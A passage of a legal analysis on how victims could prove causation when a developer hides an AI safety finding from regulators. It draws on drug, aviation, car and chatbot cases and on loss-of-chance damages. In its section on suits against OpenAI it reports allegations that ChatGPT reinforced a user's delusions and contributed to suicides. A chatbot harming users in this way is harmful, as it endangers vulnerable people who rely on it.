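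Boeing settled most of the claims confidentially, and juries set the damages in a few others. One jury awarded $28.45 million in November 2025, and a later one awarded $49.5 million (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*). A third awarded $29 million in August 2026 (BSS, 2026, *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family*). At that trial, Boeing admitted full responsibility in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

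None of these juries had to decide what the FAA would have done. The first suit to reach a verdict alleged a defective design and a failure to warn passengers and the public, according to The Fiji Times' *Boeing ordered to pay more than $28 million*, and neither claim depends on how the FAA would have acted. A hospital with strong evidence that an AI model was unsafe to release would be sensible to bring similar claims. The developer might then admit liability, as Boeing did, partly to keep its staff and records out of court. Courts may seldom decide the harder question of what a regulator would have done, because the victims with the best evidence don't need to prove it.

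### When the company must prove that officials would have refused

In drug cases, the manufacturer often raises the question of what the regulator would have done. A patient argues the label should have carried a stronger warning, and the manufacturer replies that the FDA would have rejected that warning, so federal law made it impossible to give. If the manufacturer is right, federal law displaces the patient's claim.

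The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after a physician's assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method with a known risk, although a safer method, a saline drip, was available. A Vermont jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had not adequately warned of the risk. Wyeth responded that the FDA had approved its label.

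The Court ruled for Levine. FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval if it has new evidence of a risk, although the agency can reject the change afterwards. Wyeth could therefore succeed only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. Wyeth had no such evidence. It had neither given the FDA an analysis of the specific danger nor tried to add the warning and been refused.

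The U.S. Supreme Court explained what clear evidence means in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people had broken a thigh bone while taking Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. Merck's scientists had discussed a possible problem with bone repair as early as 1990, and Merck told the FDA about it when it applied for approval. The risk was still theoretical, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995 without a warning about it. Reports of fractures then accumulated, and one doctor told Merck that hospital staff had begun to call the injury the "Fosamax Fracture".

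In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to let it add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA refused, saying stress fractures might not be clearly related to the unusual thigh fractures in the medical literature. It invited Merck to apply again, but Merck withdrew the application. In 2011, after its own analysis, the FDA ordered a warning about the unusual fractures. Merck argued that the earlier refusal proved the FDA would not have accepted such a warning sooner.

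The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning state law required, and that the FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. Only official action within the agency's legal powers counts. A judge rather than a jury decides the question, because judges have more experience interpreting agency decisions.

The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met this test. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that takes Merck's side, the trial court again ruled for the company. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed that decision. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, the appeal judges found the FDA's letter ambiguous. The agency might have doubted that Fosamax caused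 the fractures, or it might only have objected to calling them "stress fractures", in which case it might have accepted a better-worded warning. The judges applied a heavy presumption against Merck in such a close case and, as Dechert notes, required a record that made it "abundantly clear" that the company could not comply with both state and federal law.

The Supreme Court declined Merck's request for review, Bloomberg Law reported in June 2025 in *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look*. That left in place a decision that had revived 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

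The hospital must prove causation as part of its own claim, and the rule in Albrecht does not remove that burden. The rule applies to a defence that the company must prove, based on a conflict between state and federal law. If it also applied to causation, a developer that hid its finding could not argue that officials would have ignored an honest report, because it could never show that it had fully informed the regulator. The hospital can still cite Albrecht as a sign that judges distrust companies that speculate about what officials would have done with information the companies withheld.

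In Albrecht there was an official letter to interpret, but the regulator in the hospital example never wrote one. So a judge would probably decide what powers the regulator had and leave the jury to decide whether it would have used them.

### Which evidence is most persuasive

The best evidence of what a regulator would have done would be a binding rule. Suppose the law required the regulator to block any model that could carry out most of an attack on a hospital network. The hospital would only have to show that the hidden finding revealed such a model, because American courts generally presume that officials do their duty. A rule can also defeat the claim if it gives the regulator no power to act.

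Past decisions come next, if there are enough of them and they are similar enough. If the other two links in the example stay the same, the hospital needs a probability of regulatory action above 0.83. Seven orders in ten comparable cases would not be enough, and even nine could be disputed, because ten cases are a small sample and no two models are quite alike.

Past decisions can also be hard to interpret. The FDA gave its reasons in the Fosamax letter, and more than fifteen years later judges still disagreed about what they meant. A regulator that takes no action on a report often gives no reasons. It might have thought the danger acceptable, wanted better evidence, or had nobody available to read the report.

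A regulator's actions after the truth emerges can be powerful evidence of what it would have done earlier, as they were against Boeing. But the truth often emerges because of a disaster, and officials may be responding to the disaster itself. The FAA group ordered Level D training after two crashes. The judge took that order to confirm what the group would have done in 2017, without discussing how much the deaths might have changed its attitude.

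As a rough example, suppose a court thinks it equally likely that the regulator was *active*, and would have acted on an honest report, or *passive*, and would not have. After an attack on a hospital, an active regulator would certainly withdraw the model, but a passive one might also do so, with a probability of 0.8. A withdrawal would then raise the court's probability that the regulator was active only from 0.5 to 0.56. If a whistleblower had instead revealed the finding before any attack, when a passive regulator would have acted with a probability of only 0.1, a withdrawal would have raised the figure to 0.91.

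A regulator's inaction is easier to interpret. A regulator that leaves a model on the market after an attack would probably not have blocked it beforehand, unless the developer had already fixed the problem or officials still lacked important facts. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, but Boeing's employees were still misleading the agency.

Officials' own testimony about what they would have done deserves some suspicion. They have a reason to say they would have intervened, since admitting they would have done nothing invites public criticism. Few people can say reliably how they would have handled a report they never saw, especially once they know that a hospital was attacked. Officials' testimony about routine matters, such as who read incoming reports and how long reviews took, is more useful.

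Expert testimony usually comes last, because a prediction is only as reliable as the facts behind it. An expert who has studied dozens of similar decisions can help a jury understand them, but under *Daubert* a judge may well exclude the opinion of one who merely claims to know how regulators think.

The hospital should also look for evidence in the developer's own files. People who hide a test result often do so because they expect the regulator to react to it. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive training, and the concealment makes most sense if its employees thought the truth would lead the FAA to require a higher training level. They might have been wrong, but they worked with the FAA regularly and had good reason to predict its decisions accurately. An AI developer may have other motives, such as avoiding bad publicity or keeping a method of attack secret, so the hospital would need messages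 that mention the regulator.

### Why officials rarely testify

The ruling against Boeing cites no testimony from the FAA staff who set the training level. American law makes such testimony hard to get. In United States v. Morgan (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the secretary of agriculture that limited their charges. Their lawyers questioned the secretary about how he reached the decision, including how closely he had studied the evidence. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, and compared it to questioning a judge about the reasons for a judgment. Courts now let lawyers question senior officials about their decisions only in exceptional circumstances, such as when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

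Morgan concerned a real decision, whereas the hospital would be asking about one that nobody made. A judge who won't let a lawyer ask officials why they made a decision is unlikely to welcome questions about what they would have decided in a hypothetical case, even though these might seem less intrusive because there are no private deliberations to expose. Agencies can also often withhold internal discussions that took place before a decision, so the hospital might be unable to see how officials had debated similar findings about other models.

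Junior staff may be no easier to question. In United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen (1951), a prisoner wanted FBI records, and an agent refused to hand them over because the Justice Department's rules did not allow it. The Supreme Court held that a court could not punish the agent for obeying those rules. Federal agencies now have *Touhy regulations*, which require employees to get permission before they testify or produce documents about their work. The Transportation Department's regulations, which cover the FAA, generally bar employees from giving opinion evidence in lawsuits between private parties, and asking an employee what they would have done comes close to asking for an opinion.

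Touhy regulations don't cover state officials, but California courts also require a compelling reason before a party can question the head of a state agency. European Commission staff need the Commission's permission to disclose in court what they have learned through their work, and it can refuse if the EU's interests require it.

These limits also make it hard for the developer to question officials to show that they would have ignored its report. They hurt the hospital more, because it has the burden of proof.

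A regulator might help voluntarily, since the developer deceived it too. A signed statement from the regulator explaining how it handled similar findings would be valuable. But the hospital should not count on the government's support. The Justice Department accused Boeing of defrauding the FAA, yet still argued that the fraud had not caused the deaths.

### What evidence exists about AI regulators

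As of December 2026, neither the EU nor any of the three American states with frontier AI laws requires officials to block a model after a particular test result. A developer's promise of extra safeguards in its own framework comes closer to a binding rule, but it is better evidence of what the developer would have done than of what the regulator would have done.

No authority is known to have ordered a frontier model held back under these laws, so the hospital has no past decisions to support its case. The developer has something closer to a record, because Britain's AISI has published test results at least as alarming as the hypothetical hospital finding, and no authority is known to have withdrawn the models concerned. The developer would argue that officials who did not act on a published result would probably not have acted on a similar one in a confidential report.

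The hospital has some good answers to the comparison with the OpenAI models. AISI has no power to withdraw a model, and the Commission could not do so until August 2026. AISI also tested the OpenAI models without their safeguards, so its results did not show what criminals could do with the public versions. A finding that attackers could also bypass the safeguards would be more serious. Still, the comparison probably favours the developer, and it will favour developers more if authorities continue to leave such models alone.

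California's suit against OpenAI and the Commission's reported plans to investigate came months after the incidents that prompted them, so they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone would have acted on a warning alone.

Expert evidence would be available but limited. Former government testers could explain how serious a finding was and how officials normally studied such results, but they would have few past decisions from which to predict what a regulator would have ordered. An expert could draw on the record of the FAA or the FDA, but those agencies have spent decades approving products before anyone can use them. A developer could reasonably object that a new regulator with a small staff and no duty to approve anything would behave differently.

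The hospital's best evidence in 2026 would therefore probably come from inside the developer. An email in which an executive proposed cutting the hospital test from the report "because the Commission will make us delay" would be stronger evidence than most expert testimony. It would suggest that officials were likely to act, and that the people closest to the decision expected them to do so before the release. It might also show that the developer would have delayed the model voluntarily if it could not have hidden the result.

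## Cases on concealed product defects

An email about cutting the hospital test could also help the hospital in a claim that doesn't depend on a regulator. Several car companies have hidden a danger or an accident from the people who should have been told. Their victims mostly sought compensation because the product was defective or the company had not warned its users. When they used the concealment, they did so mainly to show what the company knew, and they did not have to prove what a safety agency would have done.

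### Paying the deceived and paying the injured

Some General Motors (GM) cars had an ignition switch that slipped too easily out of the "run" position, which could disable the front airbags before a crash. GM engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch did not meet the company's own specifications, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. The company later rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In June 2005 it told the public that the switch was not a safety problem.

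By spring 2012, some GM supervisors and lawyers knew that the ignition switch could disable airbags and that people had died in crashes where this might have happened. GM had five days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, but took about 20 months, until February 2014. For about the first year of that delay, dealers kept selling used cars that contained the switch and that GM had certified as meeting safety standards.

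In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud, but agreed to defer the case. GM admitted the facts and forfeited $900 million to the government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company* (2015), the people who might be entitled to compensation as a result were buyers of certified used cars whom GM had misled and who had lost money.

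People hurt in crashes could apply to a separate fund that GM had set up, which received more than 4,300 claims and eventually paid about $595 million. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) puts the confirmed cases at 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. GM itself had acknowledged only 15 deaths, so the count depended heavily on who judged causation and how strictly. Claimants had to link the crash to the switch. The fund rejected claims if the airbags had inflated, since that suggested the switch had stayed on, but it did not reduce awards for careless driving. Claimants did not have to show that an earlier report would have led to a recall, or that the owner would have had the car repaired in time.

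This especially helped people who crashed before 2012. A claim based on the late report would not have helped them, because they crashed before the concealment that prosecutors charged, but the switch was just as defective in 2008 as in 2013.

Someone who crashed in 2013 would also have had an unusually good argument about the report, because federal law required GM to recall cars once it had concluded that they had a safety defect. The recall did not depend on an official's judgment, so the main uncertainty was whether the owner would have brought the car in. An AI law that required a developer to withdraw or fix a model after a specified test result would help the hospital in the same way.

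Proving that a company concealed a defect is not enough if the defect did not cause the crash. In March 2016 a federal jury in New York heard a case about a pile-up on an icy New Orleans bridge that had happened weeks before GM's ignition-switch recall. The jury found that the car was unreasonably dangerous and that GM had failed to warn about it, but the plaintiffs received nothing because the jury also found that the switch had not caused the crash.

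From 2000 to 2015, the Japanese airbag parts manufacturer Takata gave carmakers false test data on inflators that could burst and throw metal fragments at people in the car. Its executives kept withholding the true results after ruptures had injured and killed people. In February 2017, Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and was ordered to pay a $25 million fine, $850 million to carmakers for recall costs, and $125 million to injured people who had not already settled (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*).

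The carmakers received nearly seven times as much as the injured because Takata's crime was deceiving the carmakers. Fortune (2017) reported that lawyers for some of the injured objected to the deal. Takata filed for bankruptcy four months later, which made it harder for anyone else to collect. An injured driver could establish a claim without the test data by showing that the inflator had burst and caused the injury. The false data could then help prove that Takata had known of the danger.

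An AI developer that falsified its evaluations could face claims from the same two groups. A business that built a product on the model after reading the false results would resemble the carmakers and could seek compensation for its own losses. The hospital would resemble the injured drivers, except that criminals using the model, rather than a part that burst, caused its injury.

### An omission that came after the injury

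Concealment cannot cause a harm that has already happened. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA the day after the accident left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise gave NHTSA a video showing the dragging that same day, but it did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of another report ten days after the accident. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the resolution in November 2024 in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted filing a false record and paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The offence required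 intent to influence the investigation, but prosecutors did not have to show that the omission had any effect.

The pedestrian reportedly settled with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million. A claim over the report would have failed because the car had dragged her before anyone wrote it, but that timing would not have defeated a claim over the car's failure to detect her.

If another Cruise car had hurt a second pedestrian later that month, that victim could have made a much better argument about concealment. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, said that Cruise had not at first shown it footage of the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days after receiving the full video. The second victim could therefore have shown that the department had the power to stop the cars and used it after learning the truth. The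 remaining dispute would have been whether the department would have acted as quickly if Cruise had been frank on the first day. Nobody yet has evidence this good about how an AI regulator would respond.

### Warning a driver to protect bystanders

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone, looked down for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

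McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was badly designed and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. They said the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver's attention with a camera, and braked for the obstacle. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

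Neither victim could have read a warning in McGee's car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains that Florida courts regularly allow bystanders to sue over a failure to warn someone else. In an earlier case, a woman with breathing problems from paint fumes at work sued the manufacturer for not warning the painters. The test is whether a proper warning would have changed the user's behaviour.

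McGee had never looked at the owner's manual. In Florida, that normally defeats a claim about inadequate warnings, because he would not have read a better-worded warning either. But the manual was only available electronically, and an expert said it was difficult to access. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it. The messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the risk of injury or death, so they were closer to instructions than warnings.

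Tesla also argued that McGee might have reached for the phone in any car. The victims' experts agreed this was possible, but the judge held that the victims did not have to rule it out with certainty to get a trial. The jury still had to imagine how McGee would have behaved, but he was only one driver and had testified under oath. The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned it.

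In the same order, the court dismissed a claim that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The victims cited Randi W., the Californian case about misleading job references, but Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. A hospital suing over a misleading risk report would therefore find it harder to win in Florida than in California. It might have a better chance if it could prove that the developer lied, because Florida law extends liability further for fraud than for careless statements.

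In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's death and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

### What Tesla knew before the crash

The case for punitive damages rested partly on a warning from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order companies to change their products. After an earlier Autopilot crash, the board had recommended that Tesla restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. There was evidence that Tesla could have done this and chose not to. Judge Bloom held before trial that a jury could find that this choice showed reckless disregard for human life.

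A claim that a company failed to report a danger is weaker if the authority already knew about it. In Benavides, however, the authority's earlier knowledge helped the victims, because the board's recommendation proved that Tesla knew too. The hospital could similarly use the hidden test result to show what the developer knew when it released the model, whether or not a regulator would have acted on the result.

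The parties at the trial also argued about missing data. Within moments of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a record of what its cameras detected, but the company later said that it did not have the record. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer in 2024. Tesla then said that the record had been on its servers all along. The company's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the record on purpose, but made it repay what the victims had spent on retrieving it.

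Tesla (2025) complained in its motion for a new trial that this evidence had inflamed the jury. According to the motion, Judge Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, which Florida law reserves for the conduct that caused the harm. But the judge let the victims' lawyers argue that the handling showed Tesla knew its product was at fault. Public claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, could not justify punitive damages either, because McGee never heard them.

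These rulings suggest that the main ground for punitive damages is selling a product despite knowing that it is dangerous. Concealment helps to prove that knowledge but is a weaker ground by itself. If an AI developer deleted a test result after the attack on the hospital, the deletion would look terrible but could not have contributed to the attack. Hiding the result before release could have contributed, especially if the developer hid it to avoid adding a safeguard.

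Judge Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several other business groups joined, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding new safety technology. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed, or else the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

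The punitive award is probably the more vulnerable part. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, because the system met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. An AI developer whose safeguards matched its competitors' would make the same argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the Tesla appeal as pending in August, and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

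### Which of these claims the hospital could use

The hospital could not use the failure-to-warn claim that worked in Benavides. A bystander whom no warning could reach can recover on such a claim only if someone else would have received the warning and acted on it to protect them. McGee was careless but presumably did not want to crash, so a better warning might have saved two strangers. The people using the AI model wanted to attack the hospital, and the heeding presumption, which lets a court assume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, makes no sense for a user who intends the harm.

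The developer might have warned hospitals directly, although most were not its customers. The hospital would need to show that a specific warning could have reached it and led it to fix the weakness the criminals used.

A design claim looks more promising. The hospital would argue that the developer should have released the model with safeguards that blocked this kind of attack. If those safeguards would have worked as reliably as the regulator's order in the example, the calculation no longer depends on whether the regulator would have responded. The probability of avoiding the loss then rises from 0.42 to 0.6, and the hospital would win on causation.

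The hidden finding would help such a claim by showing that the danger was foreseeable. The developer's files might also show that engineers had proposed a fix. The hospital would want evidence like GM's rejected key, because it was a specific and cheap alternative. One of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

The hospital would first have to persuade the court to treat an AI model as a product, or sue for negligent design instead. It would also need an expert to show that better safeguards existed and would have resisted determined criminals. The developer could reply that nothing available at the time would have prevented the harm, as Tesla argues about cars in 2019. These are difficult questions, but engineers can test safeguards in a way that nobody can test what a regulator would have decided.

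### Suits over OpenAI's safety testing

Many plaintiffs have already taken this approach against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI cut safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch it before a Google event. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It says that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

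A December 2025 suit makes a similar allegation on behalf of a bystander, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate says that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her, and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week over its safety team's objections. Adams, like the victims in Florida, could not have read a warning meant for the user. Her estate could argue that a better warning or a safer design would have changed how her son used the chatbot, but it would have to prove this about someone who was seriously deluded and is now dead.

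These suits mostly allege that OpenAI tested too little, not that it hid a result it already had. If the Raines argue that the shortened testing caused their son's death, they would have to show what a longer test would have found and how OpenAI would have responded. They can avoid both steps by arguing that the design caused his death and using the rushed testing as evidence that the company was careless. They would still have to prove that a safer ChatGPT would have prevented the death.

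On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next without enough testing, despite whistleblowers' concerns, and broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

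According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suits are mainly about what OpenAI told the public, rather than its failure to report a finding to a regulator. The suits could still help private victims. If the states obtain internal test results and messages and use them in open court, later plaintiffs might prove what OpenAI knew without finding all the evidence themselves. A settlement that kept the documents confidential would help those plaintiffs much less.

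Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more private suits in October. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and the other two concern adults who say that ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis. The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The group expects the suits to become part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

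All of these are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or injuries. The closest ruling came in a case against another company, Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before dying by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product for some purposes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered causation.

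### Failing to alert the police

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are closer to the hospital's problem. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over content about violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Victims' families began suing OpenAI in March 2026, first in British Columbia, alleging that it knew enough to alert the police.

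The families' argument has the same structure as a claim over a concealed evaluation finding. They have to show that the police would have taken a report seriously and acted on it, and that this would have prevented a shooting eight months later. The long gap gave the police plenty of time to act, but a visit or a short hospital stay in June might have had little effect by February.

Police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns but later returned them to their owner. The families can argue that, given this history, police would have acted again, particularly if they had known about the ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI can answer that police already knew the shooter was troubled and that their earlier steps had not lasted. Evidence of how police usually respond to reports from technology companies would help to settle the dispute.

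Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to make the report is a separate question. Its reporting threshold came from its own policy, whereas the developer in the hospital example broke a disclosure law. The families may rely on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which a patient told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained and released him. The patient killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, which may include warning that person.

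Tarasoff's parents could argue that a warning would have let their daughter protect herself whatever the police did. The Tumbler Ridge families would find that harder to argue unless the conversations identified a likely target. The shooter opened a second account after the ban, so the families could also argue that OpenAI should have kept the shooter off ChatGPT altogether. That argument does not depend on the police, but the families would have to prove that using the chatbot contributed to the shooting and that the shooter would not have gone ahead without it.

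## Compensation for a lost chance

The Tumbler Ridge families may be able to show that a report would have given the police a fair chance of preventing the shooting, but not that it probably would have prevented it. The hospital is in the same position, with its probability of 0.42, so both would lose under the but-for test. The doctrine of *loss of chance* compensates claimants in proportion to the chance they lost, so the hospital would receive 42% of its $100 million loss.

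Courts apply the doctrine to two kinds of chance. One depends on what another person would freely have decided, such as whether a seller would have agreed to better terms. The other is a medical statistic, such as the share of patients who survive a cancer found early. English courts regularly compensate lost business opportunities but have refused to compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. About half of American states do compensate patients but generally confine the doctrine to medicine.

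### When the outcome depended on someone else's decision

In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a contestant in a beauty competition did not receive proper notice of her interview and so lost her chance of being one of the winners. Nobody could know whether she would have won, but the English court let her recover for the lost chance without proving that she probably would have. Courts later did the same for people whose solicitors had missed the deadline for filing a lawsuit. Lord Nicholls explained in the House of Lords case *Gregg v Scott* (2005) that the law treats the lost opportunity in these cases as the damage. The claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities that they lost an opportunity, and the court then values it.

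The leading case is Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons (1995). A carpet and furniture retailer bought businesses from the Gillow group, including a company that had once leased several properties and passed the leases on. If the later tenants failed to pay, that company could still face claims. During negotiations, the parties deleted the seller's warranty against this risk from an early draft of the contract, and the retailer's solicitors did not properly explain the danger. Claims began the following year.

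According to Casemine's *Allied Maples Group Ltd v. Simmons & Simmons*, the retailer had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked the seller for protection if its solicitors had advised it properly. It needed to show only a real or substantial chance, which could be below one half, that the seller would have agreed. The trial judge found that the seller probably would have agreed. The Court of Appeal thought this speculative because the court had not heard from the seller, and replaced it with a finding of a substantial chance. The size of the chance affected only the amount of damages, and the retailer could bring more evidence about it later.

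The claimant in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (UK Supreme Court, 2019) was a retired miner with a hand condition caused by vibrating tools. His solicitors settled his claim for £11,600 and negligently failed to advise him that he could also claim about £17,300 for help with jobs such as gardening and decorating. The Court of Appeal gave him £14,556 for the lost chance. The Supreme Court overturned that award because the trial judge had found that he could still do these jobs without help and so could not honestly have made the claim. A claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done. If they cannot, they get nothing, even if the third party would very likely have paid.

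The hospital would have to meet this stricter test if it argued that it would have read an honest public summary and strengthened its network. It would not have to meet that test for the regulator's decision if a court accepted the comparison with Allied Maples. A land case reported by Estates Gazette, in which the claimant had received poor advice, gives some support for this. The judge found an 85% chance that the claimant would have obtained an option to buy and a 40% chance of planning permission for the additional land, at least on appeal. Planning permission depends on a public authority's judgement, much as an order against an AI model would. But planning authorities decide so many applications that an experienced surveyor can estimate the odds, and nobody has comparable experience of AI regulators.

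The court may also have to consider only what the third party would have known. *The Doctrine of Loss of Chance* (Burnett, 2020) describes another miner's case, Edwards v Hugh James Ford Simey (2019). The Supreme Court gave no weight to a medical report obtained for the later negligence suit, because the compensation scheme would have decided the original claim without one. The ruling depended heavily on that scheme's rules, but the hospital could still cite it if the developer retested the model after the attack and got a more reassuring result. The regulator would not have had that result when it read an honest report.

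### How small a chance is enough

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith declined in Allied Maples to set a minimum percentage. *Lost chance claim* records him as saying that the range ran from something that "just qualifies as real or substantial" to near certainty. But two decisions in 2015 pointed to a minimum of about 10%. In Thomas v Albutt, a barrister's negligent advice had reduced a couple's prospects in a planning dispute by 5 to 10%. Burges Salmon's *Causative limits in a professional negligence claim* (2015) reports that the judge thought this reduction too small. In Harding Homes v Bircham Dyson Bell, according to O'Grady, the judge regarded prospects of 10% or less as negligible and awarded only nominal damages.

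Lawyers now often put the threshold at 10%, but Burnett says the chance must be more than 10%, while Gatehouse Chambers' *Loss of a chance* (2023) says it can be as low as 10%. Evans (2025), in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons thirty years on*, considers the threshold a mistake, though he thinks the doctrine generally works well in practice.

The hospital example supports Evans. Suppose the evidence showed only a 0.15 probability that the regulator would have acted, which may be realistic given how little AI regulators have done so far. The overall chance would be 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.09, so the hospital would have lost a chance worth $9 million and recovered nothing. If the probability of the regulator acting were 0.17, the hospital would recover $10.2 million. A fixed threshold therefore brings back the sudden jump in damages that the doctrine was supposed to avoid. It keeps trivial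 claims out of court, but it also excludes claims as large as this one.

### Chances of surviving an illness

American courts developed the medical version mainly for patients who would probably have died anyway. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a health care provider in Washington State allegedly failed to diagnose a man's lung cancer for six months, which reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. His widow could not show that he would probably have survived with a prompt diagnosis, but the state's supreme court let her claim proceed.

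The judges disagreed about why. Roubik (1984), in *Recovery for "Loss of Chance" in a Wrongful Death Action*, explains that two judges kept death as the injury and relaxed the proof of causation needed to reach a jury. Four treated the lost chance as an injury in its own right, which the widow could prove in the ordinary way. The court did not assess damages because the case had not yet gone to trial.

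Massachusetts adopted the second theory in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of stomach trouble for years before his doctor ordered the tests that found his cancer, and he died within months. The jury valued the full loss from his death at $875,000 and found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. It therefore awarded $328,125 for the lost chance, plus $160,000 for pain and suffering.

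Chief Justice Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, upheld the award and set out a formula for later cases:

damages = full value of the loss × (chance before the negligence − chance after it)

If a death is worth $600,000 and negligence cuts the chance of survival from 45% to 15%, the family receives $600,000 × 0.30 = $180,000. This is slightly too little if only the families of patients who die can sue. Among 100 such patients, 55 would have died anyway and 30 more die because of the negligence. The 85 families receive $15.3 million in total, but the negligence caused $18 million in losses. To make the totals match, each family would need 30/85 of the full value, or about $212,000. The hospital's figure of 0.42 needs no such correction, because it is already conditional on the attack having happened.

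On the same day, in Renzi v. Paredes, Marshall (2008) extended the doctrine to a patient who had started with a better than even chance of avoiding harm. The negligence had raised her risk of harm from 42% to 70%, so it accounted for only 28 of every 70 cases of harm, and causation was still less likely than not.

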